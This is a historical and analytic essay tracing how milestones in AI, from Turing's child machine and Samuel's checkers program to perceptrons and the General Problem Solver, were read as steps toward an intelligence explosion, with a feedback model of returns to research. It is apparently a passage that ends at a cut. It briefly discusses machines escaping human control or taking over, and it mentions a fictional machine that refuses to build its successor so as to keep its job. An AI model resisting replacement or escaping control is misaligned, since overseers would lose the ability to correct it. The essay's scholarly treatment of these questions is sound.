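# From symbolic AI to machine learning and neural networks: how each step has been read as bringing an intelligence explosion closer

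## What an intelligence explosion is, and what would count as a step toward one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with machines that do tasks for which people use their minds, such as proving a theorem, reading handwriting or writing a program. The field took shape in the 1950s. Researchers at first wrote out knowledge and reasoning by hand, as symbols and rules. Later they turned to methods that derive a program's behaviour from data, and since the 2010s most of the field has worked with large neural networks, which are learning systems made of many simple connected units. In the policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Some of the paper's authors work at two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

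An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Since then, some people have repeatedly read advances in AI as steps toward an intelligence explosion, while others have doubted it.

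### The main terms

Chan and colleagues give a rough size for the acceleration, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Better software or better hardware could drive it. They focus on software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

An intelligence explosion requires recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which then helps make a better one still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, to include loops in which people still do nearly all the work and loops whose gains soon run out. Recursive self-improvement in this sense can therefore go on for a long time without producing an explosion.

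"Singularity" is a vaguer word for a point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee, and an intelligence explosion is only one proposed cause. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) distinguishes the two with an example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do skilled work, and concluded that it might double in size within months. Growth that fast would be startling, but no worker in Hanson's model is smarter than the smartest existing human or designs a smarter successor. Mathematicians also use the word in a stricter sense, in which a quantity has a singularity if it grows toward infinity as it approaches a finite date.

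Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Writers differ on what counts as fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) writes that Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" only if it takes minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it takes months or years. Below, "fast" means hours to months, and "slow" means years or longer.

Most people who write about an intelligence explosion mean growth in which the doublings come closer and closer together. Growth can be rapid without accelerating in this way. Thorstad points out that a quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, and that even one doubling every two years takes twenty. In both cases the doubling time stays constant.

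Ord raises an awkward case in between. Suppose AI made research ten times faster but the pace then stayed constant, so that each year brought a decade's worth of progress. This would probably count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, because years of work would take months. Thorstad disputes a stronger claim, that growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One can accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger one, so it matters which one a forecaster means.

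### One task, three kinds of AI

Suppose a post office wants a machine to read the handwritten digits in a postcode. A scanner divides the image of each digit into a grid of 28 by 28 squares and records how dark each square is. The machine receives those 784 numbers and has to return a digit from 0 to 9.

Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols and rules written by people. A programmer would first write code that describes the grid by the number of strokes and closed loops and how they are arranged. The programmer would then write rules saying that one closed loop with nothing attached is a 0, two stacked loops are an 8, and a loop on top of a downward stroke is a 9. Such a program is easy to inspect because every answer traces back to a rule that somebody wrote. But people write digits differently. Some leave the top of a 9 open, so that it resembles a 4, and others put a bar through their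 7s. Each habit requires another rule, and a new rule can break cases that the old ones got right. The program improves only when the programmer finds and fixes a fault.

In machine learning, a procedure fits the program's behaviour to data or experience, so programmers don't have to write that behaviour out by hand. To recognise digits, for example, a programmer collects thousands of scanned digits, each labelled with the correct answer. A very simple learning program keeps 784 adjustable numbers, called weights, for each of the ten digits, or 7,840 in all. It multiplies the darkness of each square by the matching weight, adds up the results for each digit, and picks the digit with the highest total. After a wrong answer, the training procedure raises the weights that favour the right digit and lowers those that favoured the wrong one. It repeats this over the whole collection until the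 errors stop falling. The method is crude because the squares of a digit that sits a little to the left are multiplied by the wrong weights. Programmers can get around this by replacing the raw squares with measurements they design, such as the slant of the strokes or the number of loops, but then they are again doing part of the work by hand.

A neural network is a machine-learning system that places layers of simple units between the squares and the answer. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a signal that depends on the total. With one middle layer of 30 units, the digit reader has 784 × 30 weights leading into that layer and 30 × 10 leading out of it, or 23,820 in total. Training compares the output with the right answer, works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and slightly adjusts every weight to reduce it.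 Over many examples, the middle units can come to respond to useful parts of the image, such as an edge or a curve, that a programmer would otherwise have had to specify. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

From rules to neural networks, people hand over more and more of the work of making a digit reader to machines. Training improves a network's weights without anyone adjusting them by hand, but recursive self-improvement requires a system to get better at a skill that AI research uses. A network that reads digits perfectly has no influence on the procedure that trained it, and it is no better than a poor one at designing the next digit reader.

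### The feedback model

If that condition holds, better AI supplies more research effort, but further improvements also get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates how these effects compete with a toy example. A fixed stock of computers runs one automated researcher, who writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to make the software twice as efficient. After two months, the same computers can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

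The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation for this kind of process in 1995, to describe how an economy produces new ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software, and Chan and colleagues use a version that leaves out limits on computing power and data:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · L^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) expresses what extra researchers are worth. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and λ falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) expresses how quickly good ideas run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

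(1/A) · dA/dt = L^λ / A^β

More research effort raises the growth rate, while progress already made lowers it. If β = 1 and the research staff stays the same size, software gains the same absolute amount every month, so a first doubling that takes 12 months is followed by a second that takes 24 and a third that takes 48. To hold the growth rate steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of A requires 2^(β/λ) times as much effort as the last.

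The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, written r. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. To keep progress steady, research effort must grow by a factor of four with each doubling of software quality if r = 0.5, by a factor of two if r = 1, and by a factor of about 1.4 if r = 2.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort, L, rises in proportion to A. Growth speeds up if the next doubling of A needs less than twice the effort (r above 1) and slows down if it needs more (r below 1). The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

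With β = 1, that factor is 2^(1−r). The table gives the length of each doubling in months if the first takes a year.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 6 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 135 | 60 | 23.25 |

Each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before if r = 0.5, and half as long if r = 2. With r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never passes 24. Infinitely many doublings would fit into those two years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

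The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but not by how much. Getting r = 2 with β = 1 requires λ = 2, which means that doubling the researchers quadruples the progress. In Jones's theory λ is at most 1, but the example uses a higher value to simplify the arithmetic. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 41 months instead of 24.

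No real process would complete such a series. As Chan and colleagues note, r must eventually drop below 1, because software will run into computational and physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes this in its model by letting the returns worsen as software nears the best that its hardware allows. Time is also an obstacle, since the fourth doubling in the right-hand column takes six weeks, whereas training a single leading system can currently take three months or more. Ord proves that if every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, and A stays finite however large the gain per trip. Still, the 32-fold gain in two years from the early part of the series would be an upheaval even if progress stopped there. The size of r and how well the equation describes AI research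 are both disputed.

### Three questions to ask of any milestone

The model suggests what to look for in the historical record. The same three questions apply to each period in the history that follows.

Did the milestone bring AI nearer to general human ability? L rises in step with A only if machines can do every kind of research work, including choosing the problem and finding out why an experiment failed. Suppose machines take over half the hours in a project and do that work instantly, while people do the other half at the old speed. The project then takes half as long as before, and further improvements in those machines can't shorten it. Superb performance at one task, such as reading digits, may therefore be a real achievement and still leave L almost entirely human.

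Asking whether a machine did part of the work of improving machines is a weak test, because the part can be very small. Better computer chips have long helped engineers design still better ones, and no explosion has followed. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar disagreement about researchers' current use of AI tools. Some observers see it as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to the move from paper to digital spreadsheets. Knowing what share of the work machines do, and whether that share grows as the machines improve, would help to decide between these views. Chan and colleagues think a growing share may be what sets AI apart from earlier technologies with feedback loops.

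One test of a step toward an intelligence explosion is whether the gains continue. A machine may improve another machine once and then be unable to make further improvements. Even a long run of acceleration can end. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the growth trend to an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

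The choice of scale can also mislead. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo, the rating system that chess players use. But Ord points out that Elo is logarithmic, so the same history looks exponential if one plots the odds of beating a fixed opponent. He adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the shape of the curve. The record of any one period can therefore show whether each gain took more or less effort than the one before, which is evidence of where the curve was heading but well short of proof.

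## Learning machines and the first statement of the argument, 1950–1965

The people who first argued for an intelligence explosion expected machines to learn. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who had broken codes together at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, both thought it impractical to write out everything an intelligent machine would need to know. Between 1950 and 1965, other researchers built the first programs and circuits that improved with practice.

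### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that he would be surprised if a computer needed more than a billion binary digits of programming to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Writing that much at his own pace of about a thousand digits a day would take sixty people fifty years, even if they threw nothing away.

Turing proposed to program a child's mind instead and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it.

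The teaching would rely partly on rewards and punishments. A reward signal makes the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and a punishment signal makes it less likely to. But the amount of information a pupil can receive this way can't exceed the number of signals, so Turing also wanted the teacher to give instructions in a language. He had taught one such machine "a few things", but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

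In this scheme a person improves the machine, but Turing also expected that computers would soon help write their own programs and predict the effects of changes to their own structure. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", a term from nuclear physics. In a small atomic pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but in a large enough pile it keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. His threshold resembles the one at r = 1 in the feedback model, but it concerns ideas multiplying within one mind. He did not say that a supercritical machine would design a better machine, and he did not claim that the analogy was a convincing argument.

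A year later, Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He predicted that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, lists the talk as the source of the idea of a rapid machine takeover and credits the intelligence explosion to Good. That seems right, since Turing's machines overtake people by learning and conversation, and no machine in the passage designs its successor.

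### Machines that build machines

The mathematician John von Neumann supplied the missing element in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch took it up in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a talk he gave in 1952 and published in 1956.

McCulloch said people naturally assume that a machine can only make machines simpler than itself. Von Neumann proposed that this limit disappears once a machine is complex enough. He imagined a general-purpose computer joined to an assembling machine and a device for copying the computer's program tape. The combination could collect parts from its surroundings, build another machine like itself, copy the program into it and release it.

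Earlier in the talk, McCulloch had described machines that learn chess by playing it. Such a machine need not even be given the rules, because it could infer them from opponents who stop playing whenever it makes an illegal move. He reasoned that if a self-copying machine could also learn, it could make other machines "better adapted to its environment". He then suggested that human beings are the product of such a process, descended from simpler robots.

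This comes close to recursive self-improvement. But McCulloch's model was biological evolution, and a machine can be better adapted to its surroundings without being better at designing machines. He also gave no reason to think each generation would arrive sooner than the last.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month summer study at Dartmouth College. Their proposal brought the name "artificial intelligence" into use. It rested on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

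The third of the proposal's seven topics was "neuron nets" and the fifth was "self-improvement". On neuron nets, the founders of the field wanted a theory of how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts. They wrote only a few lines on self-improvement, saying that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that some existing schemes for this deserved further study. They did not predict that the improvement would accelerate, but they regarded self-improvement as an ordinary research problem ten years before Good's article.

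### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that already improved itself in a narrow sense. He described it in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

The program chose a move by looking ahead. It listed its own legal moves, the opponent's possible replies and its own next moves, and usually stopped there, but it looked further if the players were in the middle of exchanging pieces. It then scored each final position. Samuel had supplied 38 measurable features of a position, such as control of the centre and freedom to move. The program used 16 of them at a time, multiplied each by a weight and added the results to a fixed term for the number of pieces on each side.

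The program then worked backward from these scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. Suppose one move allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +5 and −2, and another allows replies worth +1 and +2. The first move could lead to +5, but a good opponent would choose the reply worth −2. The program therefore picks the second move, which guarantees at least +1.

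The program also used this search to learn. It scored each position twice, once by applying the formula directly and once by looking ahead. The look-ahead score was usually more accurate because it drew on positions further into the game. If it was higher than the direct score, the formula had undervalued the position, so the program increased the weights of the features that had counted in the position's favour and reduced the weights of those that had counted against it. If the look-ahead score was lower, it did the reverse.

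Samuel had two copies of the program play each other. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during play, while the other, Beta, kept its own fixed. When Alpha won a game, Beta took over Alpha's formula, so Alpha next had to beat its own improved version. If Alpha kept losing, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights in case they had settled into a bad pattern. The program also moved features that proved of little use to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced them with others.

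Samuel judged the program a better-than-average player after 28 games of self-play. He also reported that, within eight to ten hours of machine play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. The learning was a feedback loop in which a better formula made the look-ahead scores more accurate, and those scores improved the formula further.

However, the program could only choose among features that Samuel had thought of, and he knew of no satisfactory way to have it invent its own. In 1966 it lost all eight of its games against two of the world's best players. Its skill at checkers also did not help with writing checkers programs, which Samuel still had to do.

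### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that would form its own concepts. His perceptron, announced in 1958, was an early neural network. Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) describes its parts. A grid of light-sensitive points sends signals through random connections to a set of "association units", which pass signals on to "response units" that give the answer. Some connections excite the unit they lead to and others inhibit it. In the early versions, each association unit had an adjustable "value" that multiplied its output, and reinforcement raised that value.

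Textbooks now teach a slightly later version of Rosenblatt's rule, which corrects the machine only when it makes a mistake. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the inputs to a response unit, and w₁, w₂ and so on their weights. The unit's output y is 1 if the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … is greater than 0, and otherwise 0. If t is the right answer, then after each example every weight changes as follows:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + (t − y) · xᵢ

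A correct answer makes t − y equal to 0, so the weights stay the same. If the unit outputs 0 when the correct answer is 1, the rule adds the inputs to the weights. If it outputs 1 when the correct answer is 0, the rule subtracts them.

Suppose a strip of four cells shows a shape three cells wide, and the response unit has to output 1 if the shape is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. A dark cell counts as 1 and a light cell as 0. To keep the example small, the cells connect directly to the unit, and all four weights start at 0.

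| Cells | Right answer | Weighted sum | Output | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 0 1 1 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 (wrong) | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| 0 1 1 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |

After two mistakes, the changes to the middle cells' weights have cancelled out, because both shapes cover those cells. Only the end cells now affect the answer, although nobody wrote a rule about them. The unit can also classify some shapes it was not trained on. Cells 1 1 0 0 give a sum of 1, and cells 0 0 1 1 give −1, so it classifies both correctly. But a single dark mark in the second cell gives a sum of 0, and the unit wrongly places it on the right.

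Rosenblatt and others later proved that if some set of weights gives the right answer for every example, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. For some tasks no such weights exist, and this limit became important in the late 1960s.

The press claims went far beyond such tasks. In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported a demonstration by the US Navy, which funded the work. An IBM computer simulating a perceptron had learned, after about fifty trials, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. According to the report, the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Von Neumann had studied self-reproducing machines, but the demonstration did not involve machines building machines.

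### Good's lecture on perceptrons

Good gave his lecture at IBM in December 1958, five months after the Navy's demonstration, and IBM printed it the following June. He was sceptical about the results so far. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and as far as Good knew, nobody had properly reported the experiments. A perceptron could apparently tell shapes on the left from shapes on the right, and was rumoured to tell squares from circles. Good listed choosing a good name, and the publicity and $100,000 grant that followed, among Rosenblatt's main contributions. But he supported such mathematical work on networks, as well as efforts to program logic and chess.

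In the lecture, Good also defined learning so that it could have several levels. By his definition, an organisation with an aim learns if experience changes its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. "Learning of type II" improves the method by which the procedure changes, and higher types continue the series. Samuel's program, for example, learned when it adjusted its weights. Finding a better rule for adjusting them would have been learning of type II. Good guessed that successive layers of the brain's cortex might correspond to higher and higher types.

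His passage about an explosion, at the end of the lecture, does not use this idea. He says that once a machine is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can have it design an even better one. At that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicts that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology and that people will no longer need to work. The result, he says, might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem, so it is important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

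Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a "critical size", and that the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many would then be very short. He therefore especially valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

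He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if people managed it within the next century. That puts it between about 1972 and 1989. He rated the perceptron's performance low, and the explosion he described did not depend on it. Perceptrons mattered to him because he expected an efficient intelligent machine to combine an ordinary computer with partly random networks. The computer would do the kinds of thinking that people could fully analyse, and the networks would do the rest.

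### The argument of 1965

Good developed the idea in talks in 1962 and 1963 and published it in 1965 in the yearbook *Advances in Computers*. The argument itself takes up a few sentences near the start of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
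2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

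The definition sets a very high standard. A machine that plays perfect checkers does not meet it, and neither does one that only equals people at everything. Given the second step, the third follows almost automatically, because a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity must far surpass them at design. But the definition compares the machine with individuals, and large teams design computers. To speed up the field, a machine would have to outperform the whole team or work as many copies at once.

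In the third step, Good says that the machine *could* design better machines, and in the fourth he assumes that it would. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could still gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

The condition about docility applies only to the last step. An uncontrollable machine could still set off an explosion, but it might not be the last invention people needed. Good took the danger seriously. An economist had estimated John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good put the value of an ultraintelligent machine at perhaps a million times that, while admitting that "the sign is uncertain". He nevertheless opened the article by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. According to his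 assistant, by 1998 he had come to suspect that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned that learning machines might escape their makers' control, and Samuel replied in *Science* in 1960 that a machine has no will of its own. He argued that programs only carry out people's intentions, no matter how many programs modify other programs. If he was right, keeping machines docile would be less of a problem. But an intelligence explosion could still happen, because a machine's owners could tell it to design a better one, as Good had imagined in 1959.

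Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the five-step argument does not depend on a date.

### The neural machine Good expected

Most of the article is about how such a machine might work. Good believed that the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", mainly because so many parts of a brain work at once. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. Computer components might run a million times faster, but only a small proportion of them would be active at any moment. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating together, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters.

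Good explained how the network would store knowledge with a "subassembly theory", adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to a large group of neurons, a cell assembly, that tend to fire together because earlier activity strengthened the connections between them. In Good's version, assemblies are built from smaller groups, or subassemblies, which different assemblies can share. The assemblies for "lemon" and "canary", for example, might share a subassembly that responds to yellow. Hearing "yellow" and "sour" would activate several parts of the lemon assembly but only one part of the canary assembly, so the listener would think of a lemon. Good treated the activity of a subassembly as an unconscious estimate of the probability that some property is present, so that recall involves combining many weak clues.

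The connections would learn by trial and error. Each would have a fixed set of possible strengths, with a small chance of moving up one step after successful use and down one step after long disuse. Good kept these chances small so that the machine would not change too quickly to be useful.

A network of this kind could learn the meanings of words by reinforcement, much as a child does, so it would not need a complete hand-written theory of meaning. Turing had preferred an educated machine to a fully programmed one for the same reason. Good therefore saw learning as the way to build the first ultraintelligent machine. He did not try to guess how later ones would work, since machines would be designing them.

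### The missing premise about returns

The argument moves from better machines in its third step to an explosion in its fourth. This requires the further premise that each improvement helps with the next one by more than enough to offset the added difficulty. In the feedback model, this means that r is above 1.

Good's fourth step can fail even if the first three hold. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine has an ability of 1 on some scale and designs a successor with an ability of 1.5, which designs one of 1.75, followed by 1.875 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 2. The fourth step also fails if each doubling of ability takes longer than the last, as it does in the feedback model when r is below 1. In both cases people are left behind, but only because the first machine is by definition far ahead of them.

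Good came closest to a claim about returns in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless because it was easier to produce human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. If so, going from human level to far beyond it would be cheap. He offered no evidence for the figure, and it covers only one step. The designers of the next machine might have to spend ten times as much for a smaller gain. The "critical size" in his 1959 lecture has the same limitation, since it concerns how suddenly the first good machines arrive, not what they achieve afterwards.

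Good's premises make a burst of rapid progress plausible, but they don't show that the acceleration would continue. If a machine could do all the work of a design team, and its components ran even a thousand times faster than neurons, research effort would jump as soon as the machine was switched on. Even with r below 1, the field might then make many years of progress in a short time before slowing down.

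The size of the burst would also depend on how much of the design work is thinking. Good expected designers to find the right structure for the machine by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". He warned that the experiments needed to test his subassembly theory would be laborious and expensive. A faster mind would speed up the speculation and the theory, but it would still have to wait for any experiment that faster thinking could not speed up.

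## Programs that reasoned with symbols, 1955–1974

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a vast neural network, but by 1965 most AI laboratories were building programs that manipulated symbols according to rules written by people. These programs ran on ordinary computers, while most builders of neural networks had to make special hardware, and none of them knew how to train a network with several adjustable layers. Many researchers also regarded logical reasoning as the core of intelligence, and they already had a program that could do it. ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded this work. In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million, part of which paid for AI, and it made similar grants to Carnegie and Stanford.

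### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backward from the theorem, since almost all the results would be irrelevant if it derived everything that follows from the axioms until the theorem turned up. It looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into the target theorem. If it found none, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B", where B was the target theorem, and then tried to prove A.

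One early theorem is that if p implies not-p, then p is false, or (p → ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* has an axiom (p ∨ p) → p, where ∨ means "or", and it defines p → q as ¬p ∨ q. The program substitutes ¬p for p in the axiom to get (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. It then uses the definition to replace ¬p ∨ ¬p with p → ¬p, which gives the theorem.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was better than the printed one, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Newell, Simon and Shaw submitted a short article that listed the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* apparently would not accept a machine as an author, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

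The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a better theorem prover than the Logic Theorist. In 1959 it proved 200 propositions of *Principia* and another 150 theorems in a richer logic on an IBM 704 (Zhang, 2022, *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*). For the simpler theorems Wang used a mechanical procedure that always finds a proof if there is one, so proving them didn't require heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing a solution. But Newell wanted to model human thought, and people don't prove theorems the way Wang's program did.

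### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and Shaw next tried to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge of any particular subject. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation couldn't be applied to the current state, GPS set a new goal of reaching a state where it could.

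*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a teaching page, reproduces a record of one run. The program had to turn R · (¬P → Q), "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q ∨ P) · R, "Q or P, and R". Leaving out its false starts, it went as follows:

1. R is on the left and should be on the right. A rule allows the two sides of an "and" to change places, which gives (¬P → Q) · R.
2. The left part now contains an "if" where the goal has an "or". Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", which gives (P ∨ Q) · R.
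3. P and Q are in the wrong order. The rule for changing places also works for "or", and gives (Q ∨ P) · R.
4. No difference remains, so the program stops.

The program could also solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. For each new subject, though, a person had to describe the possible situations and operations in symbols and supply a table that matched operations to differences. Much of the thinking needed to solve a hard problem goes into finding such a description. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), a memoir, records that after these early programs Newell concentrated increasingly on their "limitations and inflexibilities".

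Newell and Simon (1976) later summed up the approach in their Turing Award lecture as the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores structures made of symbols and has processes that create, copy and change them. They proposed that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system, properly organised, can be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out on inspection to be a symbol system. They offered this as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn. The hypothesis makes human-level AI a matter of finding the right program, but leaves open how hard that program is to find and whether the program could then find a better one.

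### Forecasts of human-level AI and of runaway improvement

In November 1957 Simon gave a banquet address on behalf of himself and Newell, which they published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also expected machines' abilities to increase rapidly until machines could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a chess expert recalls reading about Newell and Simon's chess program and laughing, because he "knew too much about chess".

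The best-known forecasts of the period make different claims:

| Forecast | What would happen | When | Machines improving machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer is chess champion and proves an important theorem | Within 10 years | No |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | Within 20 years | No |
| Minsky, 1966 | Programs improve themselves and evolve rapidly | No date | Yes |
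| Minsky, 1967 | Researchers substantially solve the problem of creating AI | Within a generation | No |
| Minsky, as quoted in 1970 | A machine has average human intelligence, then soon passes genius | 3 to 8 years, then months | Yes, by educating itself |

Designing computers is work that people do, so Simon's 1965 forecast implies that machines would be able to design computers by 1985. That is close to Good's second and third steps. But Simon did not predict an explosion, and few of his colleagues did.

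Minsky was the main exception. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage in which he argues that a program can improve itself substantially only if it has at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and can recognise an improvement when it finds one. He saw no reason why a machine could not do both, but judged the programs of the day "not quite smart enough", since they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", and he was unsure that people could keep control. Sense of Rebellion's *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age* quotes his sentence about rapid evolution and says designers should feel some urgency.

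Minsky's argument is more specific than Good's because he named what existing programs lacked. But like Good, he gave no reason to expect the improvements to keep coming.

The 1970 forecast comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine. It quotes Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Minsky later disputed the quotation. The article is careless enough to call Turing "Ronald", so its dates are weak evidence of what Minsky believed. The prediction of rapid self-improvement is easier to credit because it agrees with what he had himself published four years earlier.

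Many of the other researchers Darrach asked about the forecast thought the timetable wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but all of them expected such a machine. Minsky's colleagues at MIT reasoned that a computer that could program a computer would soon lead to one that could design a far more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely". At Stanford the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had taught a computer to write some programs for chemistry, expected programs that write programs in every field. Many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, dismissed talk of autonomous computers as hoopla.

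### What one perceptron unit cannot compute

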